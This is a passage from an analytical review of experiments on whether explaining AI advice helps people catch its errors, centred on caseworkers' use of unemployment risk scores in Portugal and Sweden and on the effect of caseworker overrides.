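Cohen and colleagues also calculated how the students who saw probabilities would have done under a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of the AI's wrong answers that were corrected would have been slightly lower, at 31.2%, but 95% of its correct answers would have been kept. The gain came from protecting correct advice, so it is little evidence that the students could find errors. Nobody has tested the rule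 on new participants.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

The same researchers got a very different result when they replaced the pictures with verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its correct answers and answered correctly in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Students who also saw an explanation from a language model accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and answered correctly in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, well above both the 48.5% accuracy of students without an explanation and the AI's own 60%.

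This is the pattern that the third premise requires, since the explanation helped people keep correct advice and reject wrong advice. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a slip, but the gap in accuracy is too large to be a product of that.)

A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and notice where the argument fails. The puzzles didn't allow this, because the reader had to translate a paragraph back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues can't confirm this reason, since the two studies also used different models and different explanations. But Mishra and colleagues cite work that supports it, in which Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they let the reader verify the answer.

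Links to the underlying evidence are a more direct way to make verification easy. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that attaches a citation to each figure it reports, showing the steps and intermediate results behind it. In one experiment, 90 people whose work involved data analysis read ten claims about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. They rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

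| What participants saw with each claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citation, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw no explanation rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the correct ones, so they evidently could not tell them apart. Citations seem to have solved the problem almost completely, but the software had already found the errors and coloured them red, so the bottom row shows less than it appears to. An employment service would not need caseworkers to find wrong scores if its software could already mark them.

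The middle row is the better evidence. People who saw the code, with no errors marked, rated correct claims higher and wrong claims lower than people who saw nothing. They could check whether the numbers in the claim matched the program's output. However, they gave ratings rather than making decisions, and an average close to zero suggests that many missed errors or weren't sure.

People often ignore evidence that takes effort to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links that came with an AI's answers. In their own experiment, the evidence was on the same screen, one click away. They showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, a figure for its certainty and two documents the AI had used. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could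 use a verdict or say the claim needed more research.

One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. The table compares these results with those for cars and logic questions. In the logic rows, participants counted as rejecting wrong advice only if they also found the right answer.

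| Task and explanation | Correct advice accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Fact-checking, reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |
| Verbal logic, reasons from a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
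| Verbal logic, reasons from an expert | 62.5% → 68.3% | 27.5% → 36.2% |

In the fact-checking rows, people agreed slightly more often with both correct and wrong verdicts when they saw reasons for the verdict, and slightly less often when they saw reasons for uncertainty. If these small differences are real, the explanations seem to have changed how much doubt people needed before rejecting a verdict, but not how well they recognised wrong ones.

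The fact-checkers were much better than the car buyers at telling wrong advice from correct advice, with or without an explanation. The documents probably account for much of this difference, but it is hard to be sure because every group could open them and saw how certain the AI was. Choosing "more research" is also easier than committing to the opposite verdict.

Some participants found errors by comparing the explanations with the documents. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But explanations also discouraged people from checking the documents. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Opening fewer documents seems to have done no measurable harm here, perhaps because one document was often enough. A caseworker who asks the jobseeker fewer questions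 after reading a neat list of factors could lose more information, because the answers are not stored anywhere else.

When Warren and colleagues piloted the experiment on a few volunteers, they first asked them whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The volunteers read the documents, made up their minds and largely ignored the AI. An explanation of someone else's conclusion adds little when the evidence settles the matter and people have time to read it.

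### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Designs like this are called cognitive forcing. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice but required more effort. A related proposal is for the system to list the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

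In a small study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8% when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

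On puzzles where the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident in their answers. The study had so few students that it could have missed a small benefit.

Everyone in this study answered first, so it can't show whether answering first helps. It does show that people often stuck to their first answer. When a student and the AI disagreed, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36% of the time. Sticking to an answer is useful if confident people tend to be right. The German forecasts that van den Berg and colleagues analysed suggest that this may not hold for caseworkers, whose forecasts added only a little to the statistical model. A caseworker who has to write down a forecast first might therefore defend a weak one.

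It may be better to ask the caseworker for facts than for a forecast before she sees the score. She could record whether the jobseeker has a job offer, has started a course or has stopped caring for a relative. These are the facts she is most likely to know and the model is most likely to lack. Having just written them down, she would find them harder to overlook when the score appeared. None of these experiments tested this approach.

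### Experiments with police officers

Few of the participants so far were doing work like their own jobs. Several public-sector experiments that vary the explanation come from policing. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. The officers chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI recommended one of them. Sometimes it recommended the place that experienced officers would expect, and sometimes the other. Half the time it also gave a one-sentence reason, for example that robbers often flee by the motorway.

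Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their own judgement. On a seven-point scale, their average trust was 4.73 without the reason and 4.98 with it when the advice went against their judgement, and about 5.25 either way when it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. The result gives reason not to assume that a good explanation will change an expert's mind, but it doesn't test the third premise, because neither place was established as the right answer. An officer who ignored the unexpected advice may have been correcting the AI or making a mistake.

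A newer experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared retired police officers with members of the public using a predictive policing tool. Explanations came as text, pictures or both. The combined form raised the former officers' trust in the tool but did not improve their decisions. No form helped people limit their trust to cases where it was warranted. Members of the public may be easier to persuade when they receive the advice themselves. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 citizens, in which every kind of explanation increased trust in the recommendation and willingness to follow it.

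None of these participants was a caseworker, although one trial has tested explanations on counsellors in working job centres.

### From checkable tasks to unemployment forecasts

Explanations worked best where readers could check the answer immediately, by rereading a logic question or comparing a number with a program's output. A caseworker cannot check a forecast this way. If the tool puts the shop assistant's chance of finding work within six months at 30%, the caseworker cannot tell from the screen that it should have been 60%. The experiment closest to the caseworker's task involved predicting incomes and course results from personal details, and there explanations mainly increased agreement.

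Caseworkers may do better than that experiment suggests. Its participants had only the table of details that the model had, so they had little except common sense to help them spot a wrong prediction. A caseworker also talks to the jobseeker, and an explanation may prompt her to ask the right question. But participants in the bar-chart experiment could also see facts in the applicants' CVs that contradicted the algorithm, and the chart still drew them towards the wrong rating.

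The effect of using mostly lay participants is harder to judge. Experts know more, but the police officers' answers suggest that experts also rely more on what they already believe. Online workers have nothing to lose by rejecting advice, while a caseworker may have to justify the rejection to a supervisor. The advice was also wrong unusually often in several experiments, in 40% or 50% of cases. When errors are rarer, people may stop looking for them, and each rejection is more likely to discard correct advice.

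Caseworkers can check the data behind a score, even if they can't check the forecast. The tool could show where each entry came from and when it was last updated, for example "warehouse worker, from a registration in 2019". The caseworker could then confirm or correct the entry with one question to the jobseeker. This display is more like a citation than a list of weights, and the favourable experiments give some reason to expect that it would help caseworkers deal with wrong data.

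A display that better helped caseworkers spot faulty entries would probably leave most wrong forecasts unchanged. In Sweden in 2022, correcting the inputs and rerunning the model changed the recommendation in 5% of first profilings at a meeting, while the model was wrong about roughly one person in three. Caseworkers no doubt missed some faulty entries that a better display would have caught, but many of the people with wrong forecasts will have had accurate files, with nothing to correct.

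## A field experiment with explanations in job centres

The most direct evidence on whether explanations help caseworkers comes from six job centres of an employment service in the European Union. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave caseworkers at all six centres a risk score, and those at three centres also got an explanation. They do not name the country, but the screen labels are in Portuguese, and some of the researchers had earlier built a risk model with Portugal's employment service.

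In that earlier project, *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues interviewed Portuguese caseworkers and found that some ignored their existing risk report because they did not understand it. The researchers proposed a more complex and more accurate model, with a screen that used SHAP to show the factors raising a person's risk in red and those lowering it in green. The field experiment tested a similar design.

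### Three centres with explanations and three without

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020. Whenever someone registered, a caseworker had to assess their risk of being involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. The caseworker ran the new model, which combined 95 inputs through many small decision trees, and saw a probability and a risk category of low, medium or high. They could keep or change the category, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

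In three centres, with 79 caseworkers, the screen also listed six factors behind the score and whether each raised or lowered it. The other three centres, with 77 caseworkers, had no list. For a high-risk jobseeker, the list contained the six factors that raised the risk most, so the caseworker saw only reasons for the high score.

Internal rules required caseworkers in both groups to look at the result of the agency's older model as well, according to *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment. DSSG Fellowship's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal* describes the agency's older model as also sorting people into high, medium and low risk. A caseworker could therefore see two categories that disagreed, with an explanation for only one of them.

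The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021, about 18 months after the last people registered. That was long enough to tell who had been out of work for a year.

### How the researchers found the conflict

Wan and colleagues suspected that an explanation might do harm when the caseworker believes the reason it gives is wrong. To find such reasons, they ran two lasso regressions, which keep only the strongest predictors, on the records of the three centres without explanations.

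The first regression predicted whether the model would rate a jobseeker as high-risk. Receiving a social integration subsidy was the strongest predictor, followed by being over 56. A college degree also predicted a high-risk rating, but much more weakly. The second regression predicted whether the caseworker would lower, keep or raise the model's category. A degree had the largest effect here, with caseworkers much more likely to lower a graduate's category than another jobseeker's, and less likely to raise it. A degree was the only characteristic for which the caseworkers' changes clearly went against the model's ratings.

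Suppose a 57-year-old translator with a degree has left her job by mutual agreement, and the model rates her as high-risk. A caseworker who sees only the rating may think of her age. One who also gets explanations sees six factors marked as raising her risk, including her age, her degree and the way her last job ended. It seems absurd to him that a degree would raise her risk, so he changes the category to medium. Wan and colleagues think the odd factor draws attention away from the others, which may be good reasons for the rating. They did not measure what caseworkers looked at, so their account is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it.

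They also never asked the caseworkers what they believed about graduates, but inferred a shared belief from the overrides. Caseworkers may have lowered graduates' categories because they had information about them that the model lacked, so their belief could be correct even where it conflicted with the model. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, conclude that caseworkers in Flanders appear to hold valuable private information about jobseekers.

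### What happened to accuracy

The main results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high-risk. Caseworkers were right to keep that rating if the person stayed unemployed for a year, and right to lower it otherwise. The researchers analysed cases in which a degree was one of the six factors separately from the rest. For centres that had no list, they worked out which factors the screen would have shown, so they could compare the same kind of case in both groups.

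The regression has this form:

**accuracy = b₀ + b₁E + b₂C + b₃(E × C) + b₄(risk score) + an adjustment for the calendar quarter**

E is 1 in the centres with explanations and 0 in the others, and C is 1 if a degree was, or would have been, on the list. The regression is linear, so its coefficients can be read as percentage points. Explanations lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.5 points when no degree was on the list (b₁ = −3.5), and by a further 10.4 points when one was (b₃ = −10.4). Caseworkers with explanations were therefore 13.9 points less accurate than caseworkers without them when a degree was on the list.

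In laboratory experiments, explanations mostly made people agree more with the advice. If that had happened here, accuracy should have gone up, as long as the model was right more than half the time. Caseworkers with explanations must instead have overridden more correct predictions, accepted more wrong ones, or both. Wan and colleagues do not report hit rates and false alarm rates, so we cannot tell which.

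A second regression separates the predictions that caseworkers kept from those they overrode, and a third does the same for confidence. Adding up the coefficients gives the differences between centres with and without explanations:

| High-risk prediction | Accuracy with explanations (percentage points) | Confidence with explanations (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree on the list, caseworker kept it | −7.3 | +0.165 |
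| Degree on the list, caseworker overrode it | −19.2 | −0.058 |
| No degree on the list, caseworker kept it | −2.4 | −0.006 |
| No degree on the list, caseworker overrode it | +2.3 | +0.102 |

The largest loss came when caseworkers overrode a prediction that listed a degree. But this breakdown is less reliable than the overall figure of 13.9 points, because explanations may also have changed which predictions caseworkers overrode. The paper gives no override rates, but a rough calculation from its coefficients suggests that the explanations increased overriding, unless caseworkers without them already overrode more than half of these predictions. For example, if caseworkers without explanations overrode 30% of them, those with explanations would have overridden about 41%.

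Results from the centres without explanations hint that caseworkers had some reason for their doubts about the model. When an explanation would not have listed a degree, decisions to override a prediction were right 43.3 percentage points less often than decisions to keep one. When it would have listed a degree, the gap was only 15.6 points. Since keeping a prediction is right exactly when overriding it would be wrong, these gaps imply that roughly 58% of the high-risk predictions that relied on a degree came true, compared with about 72% of the others (giving the kept and overridden groups equal weight). The model seems to have been weaker when it relied on a degree, so a caseworker who could tell these cases apart had more errors to fix. In the centres with explanations, the gap for these cases was 27.5 points, so telling caseworkers that the score relied on a degree did not help them use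 their doubts well.

### More confidence without more accuracy

When a degree was on the list and caseworkers kept the prediction, explanations raised their confidence by 0.165 points. This rise is small compared with the average confidence without explanations, about 3.7 out of 5, but accuracy did not rise with it and may have fallen.

Wan and colleagues suggest that reading a reason made caseworkers surer, even when they disagreed with it, because it cleared up confusion. In the centres without explanations, caseworkers who kept such predictions were 0.1 points less confident than those who kept other high-risk predictions, perhaps because they could not see why the model had rated a graduate as high-risk. Caseworkers who had the list could see a reason, whether or not the score was right.

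In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues studied confidence across all three risk categories. They identified seven characteristics that strongly influenced caseworkers' final assessments, such as age and earlier long-term unemployment, and counted how many of them were among the six factors on the list. The difference in confidence between cases with at least four matches and cases with none was 0.284 points larger in the centres with explanations than in the others. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

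Most of that difference came from a fall in confidence when nothing matched. With no matches, explanations lowered confidence by 0.250 points, and with four or more they raised it by only 0.034. The fall in confidence after unfamiliar reasons is hard to square with the later result that caseworkers were more confident when they disagreed with a reason. Caseworkers unsettled by that reason may have overridden the prediction, leaving the less troubled ones among those who kept it.

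The 2022 paper argues that unwarranted confidence can lead to worse decisions, for example when a caseworker has one place on a programme and two jobseekers with the same score. It did not test this against outcomes. Even so, both papers give an agency good reason to distrust surveys in which staff report feeling surer with explanations. Caseworkers can feel surer because a list matches their own view or resolves something that puzzled them, and both can happen when the score is wrong.

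### Two earlier papers

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) reached a milder conclusion in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, finding that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. This appears to be an earlier account of the same intervention, since the 2022 paper refers readers to it for a fuller description of the experiment.

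The overall effect could be negligible even with a loss of 13.9 points in some cases. The six centres recorded about 44,900 registrations during the experiment, so the 5,728 high-risk predictions cover about 13% of them if each belongs to a different registration. If a quarter of those predictions had a degree on the list, and explanations made no difference to low-risk and medium-risk cases, accuracy would fall by about 6 points among high-risk predictions but by less than 1 point across all registrations. The 2021 paper may also have measured quality differently, because the researchers did not collect the outcomes behind the later result until December of that year.

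The loss would matter even if the average barely changed, because high-risk predictions single people out for help. A caseworker who wrongly lowers one may leave someone without support they need.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied how caseworkers in a public employment service perceived and used such a system, and how attached to or detached from the decisions they felt. They found that using the system well was complicated in practice. The study provides background to the experiment but does not test explanations again. It came out in the year the experiment ended, so it probably describes the older system. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 papers all seem to draw on the same six centres, so they count as one experiment rather than three separate findings.

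### How much six job centres can show

Wan and colleagues randomly chose three of the six centres to get explanations, and there are only 20 ways to make that choice. Even if explanations had no effect, the choice that makes them look worst would come up one time in 20. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if explanations make no difference, so a test based on that random choice could not yield one below 0.05, or below 0.1 if it allowed for effects in either direction. Yet Wan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the 10.4-point loss. They do not mention adjusting their standard errors for randomising by centre, and the randomisation test in the 2022 paper shuffled individual cases rather than centres.

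The adjustment could matter a great deal. Each centre contributed about 955 high-risk predictions on average. If just 1% of the variation in accuracy lay between centres, the standard error for a simple comparison of the two groups should be about 3.2 times as large as the usual formula gives (√(1 + 954 × 0.01)). The reported standard error of the 3.5-point loss would then grow from 1.5 points to nearly 5. Chance could easily account for the loss, and a moderate benefit from explanations would also be possible.

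The 10.4-point loss is better supported, because it comes from comparing two kinds of case within the same centres. If everybody's predictions are less accurate in one centre, that affects both kinds. But the comparison could still mislead if the model's errors about graduates differed between centres, as they might between a university city and an industrial town. The paper reports how many people registered at each centre before the experiment, but not how accurate the caseworkers there were at that time, which would have helped to rule this out.

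The 2022 paper found that the two groups of caseworkers were similar in age, education, experience and gender, but differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month. It argues that differences between centres are unlikely to explain the results on confidence, because the effect generally grew as more factors matched. This argument is reasonable for confidence but does not apply to accuracy.

Wan and colleagues chose a degree as the conflicting factor only after looking at the records. They based the choice on how caseworkers overrode the model, without using the outcomes, so it does not by itself create a loss of accuracy. But they tested only one conflicting factor and report accuracy only for high-risk predictions. An experiment with the factor named in advance would be more convincing.

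The pandemic began partway through the experiment. Final assessments of high-risk cases were about 8 points more accurate for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019, probably because many more of the 2020 group failed to find work. The regression removes any change that affected all centres equally, but not one that harmed some local economies more than others. With three centres in each group, one badly affected town could noticeably change the result.

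As in Sweden, the outcomes depend partly on what caseworkers did. In Portugal, the caseworker and the jobseeker draw up a plan together, and the risk score may influence which plan they choose. Suppose an explanation helps a caseworker choose a better plan for the translator, and she finds work within the year. The high-risk rating then counts as wrong, which lowers the caseworker's measured accuracy if they kept it. This could account for some of the 7.3-point loss on kept predictions. It does not explain the larger loss on overrides, where finding work counts in the caseworker's favour.

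The scoring was also crude. Changing a person's risk from high to medium counted as a prediction that they would find work within a year, just as changing it from high to low did. A caseworker who thought the model had only somewhat overstated a graduate's risk could therefore be counted as wrong if the graduate stayed unemployed, even though medium might have been a reasonable rating.

Despite all this, the experiment deserves more weight than most of the laboratory studies because its caseworkers were doing their normal work. It is moderate evidence that a list of factors can make caseworkers' decisions worse when one of the factors looks wrong to them. It is much weaker evidence that explanations do harm in general, and it provides no evidence that they helped caseworkers judge high-risk predictions more accurately.

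### What the caseworkers were missing

The caseworkers could see that a degree had raised the risk, but not why. Wan and colleagues argue that showing the reasons for a score does little good if the caseworker disagrees with the model, and they propose four remedies. Caseworkers should learn how the developers trained the model and why a degree might be linked to long unemployment. The system should take caseworkers' beliefs into account. When caseworkers and the model disagree, there should be a way to weigh the arguments and evidence on both sides. And caseworkers should find out how accurate they and the model have been, which nobody told them during the experiment.

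The 2022 paper also recommends teaching caseworkers how the model works in general and where it falls short, and discouraging them from reading the factors as causes of unemployment. It recommends that agencies audit the decisions as well as the algorithm. The experiment included none of these remedies, so it is unknown whether they would have prevented the loss.

Feedback seems the most promising of them, since it could show caseworkers whether their doubts about graduates were justified. But it may not be enough on its own, because participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment also had feedback, and explanations still drew them towards wrong predictions. Caseworkers in a job centre would also have to wait a year to find out whether a prediction was right. The 5,728 high-risk predictions average about 37 per caseworker over nine months, and only some of those listed a degree. A caseworker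 could not learn much from so few, so the agency would have to pool the results from all its centres and show staff how often graduates with a high-risk rating had stayed unemployed.

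## Whether overrides improve decisions

The fourth premise is that caseworkers' overrides improve decisions overall. Testing this requires a standard for judging decisions and an estimate of what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the tool. Rambjer's study of the Swedish service has both, which makes it the most direct test so far.

### Need and benefit

An employment service with 100 places on a course could give them to the people least likely to find work on their own, or to the people whose chances the course would improve most. Rambjer puts both aims into one rule. A jobseeker should get a place if

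**α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ > s**

Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, so 1 − y₀ is their risk of staying unemployed. The programme's effect, γ, is how much it would raise that chance. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much the agency cares about need relative to benefit. The agency sets the threshold s so that the number of people above it matches the number of places.

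Suppose jobseeker A has a risk of 0.8, and the course would raise her chance of work by 0.02. Jobseeker B has a risk of 0.5, and the course would raise his chance by 0.10. If α is 0.5, A comes first, with 0.41 against 0.30. If α is 0.1, B comes first, with 0.14 against 0.098. The order switches at an α of about 0.21. Risks usually differ between people much more than programme effects do, so need dominates the sum unless α is small. A low α therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agency cares very little about need. The choice of α matters for employment, because a hundred places would produce 2 extra jobs if they went to people like A and 10 if they went to people like B.

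Rambjer proves that, for an agency that values both aims, ranking people by risk alone is best only if the programme's effect never rises with the chance of finding work. Pretrial detention roughly meets the equivalent condition, because jailing defendants prevents the most crime where the risk of crime is highest. Training courses are different because, although studies tend to find larger effects for jobseekers at higher risk, they compare broad groups, and the pattern need not hold for any two people. A caseworker could therefore improve on a perfect forecast by noticing that B would gain more than A.

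An explanation of the risk score would not help her notice this. It might show that age and a long spell without work raised A's score to 0.8, but it contains nothing about the 0.02, because the model never estimated that number. It could even mislead her. If little schooling is at the top of the list, a course seems the obvious remedy, but the explanation doesn't show how much a course helps people with little schooling.

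Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, distinguish profiling systems, which predict a jobseeker's outcome without a programme, from targeting systems, which predict the outcome under each available programme and suggest the best one. They consider targeting preferable when an agency offers very different programmes and a person's risk is a poor guide to how those programmes would affect them. They add that caseworkers find it hard to learn these effects for themselves because each sees few clients and often loses track of them once they leave the register. Two earlier Swiss studies they cite found that caseworkers seemed to choose programmes no better than random allocation would have.

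### How chance assigned Swedish caseworkers

Caseworkers who override often may see different kinds of jobseekers from those who override rarely, which would make a simple comparison of the two groups of caseworkers misleading. Sweden's booking system largely avoided this problem because jobseekers could not choose their caseworker and all caseworkers rotated through all kinds of time slots. Rambjer checked whether the resulting assignments resembled random ones. Jobseekers' characteristics, such as age and country of birth, strongly predicted their scores but had almost no relation to how often their caseworker overrode the tool.

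Her data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The data exclude people under 25 and people who dealt with local offices, whose prospects were generally worse, so the results may not apply to some of the jobseekers who most need help. On average, caseworkers overrode the tool in 13.5% of cases.

Caseworkers moved no one into job search assistance against the recommendation, apparently because this required a committee's approval. They had to give a written reason to override a recommendation for job search assistance, but they still overrode most such recommendations, so a duty to give reasons does not in itself stop overrides. Polish caseworkers also had to give reasons and almost never overrode. Who reads the reasons and how much time caseworkers have to write them probably matter more than the duty itself.

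Rambjer also found that near the cutoff, the tool's recommendation seems to have made no difference to whether caseworkers sent jobseekers to a programme. The recommendation switches from a programme to independent search when scores rise past the cutoff. If caseworkers had been deferring to it, the share of jobseekers they sent to a programme should have dropped abruptly at that point, but it changed smoothly. This is good evidence against automation bias in borderline cases. However, most jobseekers scored well above the cutoff, and caseworkers might still have agreed with the tool out of habit in those cases.

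### Estimating what the tool would have done alone

It is easy to reconstruct whom the tool would have sent to independent search, because Rambjer had everyone's score. It is harder to know how those people would have fared. Caseworkers sent some of them to programmes, and nobody can observe whether they would have found work without one. Rambjer dealt with this using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for bail decisions. It works like this:

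1. Choose a cutoff and keep only the jobseekers who score above it. With that cutoff, the tool would have sent all of them to independent search.
2. For each caseworker, work out what share of these people she sent to independent search, and how many of those she sent found full-time work within six months.
3. Draw a line through the results for all caseworkers and extend it to an imaginary caseworker who sends everyone to independent search. Chance decided who met whom, so her result estimates how the whole group would have fared without programmes.
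4. Repeat this for many cutoffs. Then compare each caseworker with the cutoff that would have sent the same share of people to independent search as she did.

Suppose some caseworkers send 80% of the group to independent search, and 60% of those sent find work. Other caseworkers send 90%, and 58% of those sent find work. Extending the line through these two points to 100% gives an estimate that 56% of the whole group would find work if everyone were sent to independent search.

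Comparing equal shares matters because a caseworker who keeps fewer people in independent search can be more selective about them. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, 91% of jobseekers would have gone to independent search, and an estimated 56.6% of those would have found work. Instead, 87.4% went, and 56.5% of them found work. The two employment rates are almost the same, but the caseworkers' rate should have been higher because they moved more people into programmes.

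The estimate depends on extending the line correctly. In the full sample, caseworkers sent between 71% and 97% of people to independent search, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the data. Rambjer also tried a method that needs no line. She assumed first the worst and then the best outcome for everyone whose outcome she could not observe, but the resulting range was too wide to show whether the tool or the caseworkers did better.

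### What the overrides did

Caseworkers' decisions matched need less well than the tool's. If the tool had assigned the same share of people to independent search, the employment rate in that group would have been 1.3 percentage points higher, so caseworkers left more people there who could not find work by themselves. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Rambjer adjusted for luck by pulling each caseworker's result towards the average, which also lowers the results of caseworkers who did well through skill.

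Compared with choosing people at random, caseworkers still raised the employment rate in independent search by 0.5 points, while the tool raised it by 1.8. (The paper states once that caseworkers did worse than chance, but its results table shows they did better.) The model's raw score would have raised the rate by 2.8 points. The agency's cutoffs reduced that gain by 1.0 point because they gave priority to people who had already been unemployed for a long time. This reduction was nearly as large as the 1.3 points lost through caseworkers' overrides.

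Matching places to need less well would be acceptable if caseworkers had given them to people who benefited more, in which case total employment should have risen. To test this, Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker who often deviated with those who met one who rarely did. The share of people in full-time work within six months was 1.4 percentage points lower at the average deviation rate than with no deviations. After twelve months, the estimated difference was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

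People on a course have less time to look for work, which could explain part of the early loss, but the loss remained when Rambjer excluded people who were still in a programme at the follow-up. She also found that most of the loss came from which people caseworkers sent to programmes, not how many. Some training may take more than a year to help, and she cannot rule that out with her data.

The 1.4-point estimate also assumes a caseworker who never overrides, even for someone who starts a job next week, which no agency would want. The estimate is weaker evidence that abolishing overrides would raise employment by 1.4 points than it is that caseworkers who override more do worse.

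### Overrides out of programmes and into them

Caseworkers' written reasons give a better idea of which overrides worked. Rambjer read and classified their reasons for leaving people in independent search when the tool had recommended job search assistance. She compared these people's employment rate after six months with 55.6%, her estimate for all jobseekers without a programme.

| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Employment compared with 55.6% (percentage points) |
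|---|---|---|
| Already works part-time or has a job starting soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Has a good chance of finding work, in the caseworker's view | 502 | +6.8 |
| Gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

The most successful overrides relied on a definite fact the model did not have. Caseworkers' own forecasts were also better than average, but by much less. Rambjer takes this as a sign that they could predict employment to some extent, but warns that the comparison is imperfect. The tool could recommend job search assistance only to people unemployed for at least 180 days, whose prospects may have been worse than those of jobseekers in general. If so, the caseworkers' forecasts were better than the table suggests.

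In three of the rows, caseworkers were mostly applying the agency's guidelines, which exclude people who already have some work or a job about to start, sit on a company's board, or get help from elsewhere. It would be unfair to count such overrides as errors of judgement when the person stays unemployed, because the caseworker was not trying to correct a forecast. Overrides for people who declined are harder to judge. Caseworkers could have insisted, and the jobseeker would then have risked losing benefits. Few of these people found work soon, so they probably needed help, but an unwanted programme might not have helped them.

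Caseworkers also overrode recommendations for intensive support, which required no written reason. Across all 6,607 people whom they kept out of a recommended programme of either kind, employment was only about one point below the benchmark. This is a good result, because the tool had selected these people for their poor prospects. A rough calculation from Rambjer's averages suggests that about 45% of everyone the tool recommended for a programme would have found work without one, compared with 54% to 55% of those whom caseworkers kept out. Caseworkers seem to have been fairly good at recognising who could find work without a programme.

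The harm may therefore have come from overrides in the other direction. Caseworkers put 10,953 people into intensive support despite a recommendation of independent search, and these were more than 60% of all switches between independent search and a programme. Rambjer's separate estimates at six months are consistent with this, with lower employment after overrides into programmes and higher employment after overrides out of them, but both are too imprecise to rely on.

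She suggests that caseworkers tried to pick people who would benefit but failed, either because they misjudged who would gain or because they expected too much of the programmes. That is plausible, but nobody recorded why caseworkers made these overrides. They may also have been responding to a jobseeker's request for a course, or to an illness that made immediate work unrealistic.

The 20% of caseworkers who did better than the tool had about the same experience and pay as the others. They overrode the tool slightly less often, in 12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%. More of their jobseekers found work overall, but this is partly because Rambjer selected these caseworkers by how many of their jobseekers in independent search found work. An agency could not learn much from these differences about how to train other caseworkers to do the same.

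### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to a programme. Rambjer counts this as an improvement in fairness because she holds that two groups should receive programmes in inverse proportion to their average chances of finding work, and the tool recommended programmes for many more immigrants than that standard implies.

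This measure can indicate bias even when a forecast is perfect. Suppose that one group's chances of finding work average 60% and another's average 50%, and that chances within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the agency gives a programme to everyone whose chance is below 30%, it will select about 2% of the first group and 9% of the second, a ratio of four to one. Rambjer's measure allows a ratio of only 1.2 to one. The Swedish tool may well have underestimated immigrants' chances, since its data were poor and it relied heavily on neighbourhood statistics, but the difference in recommendations is not proof of this.

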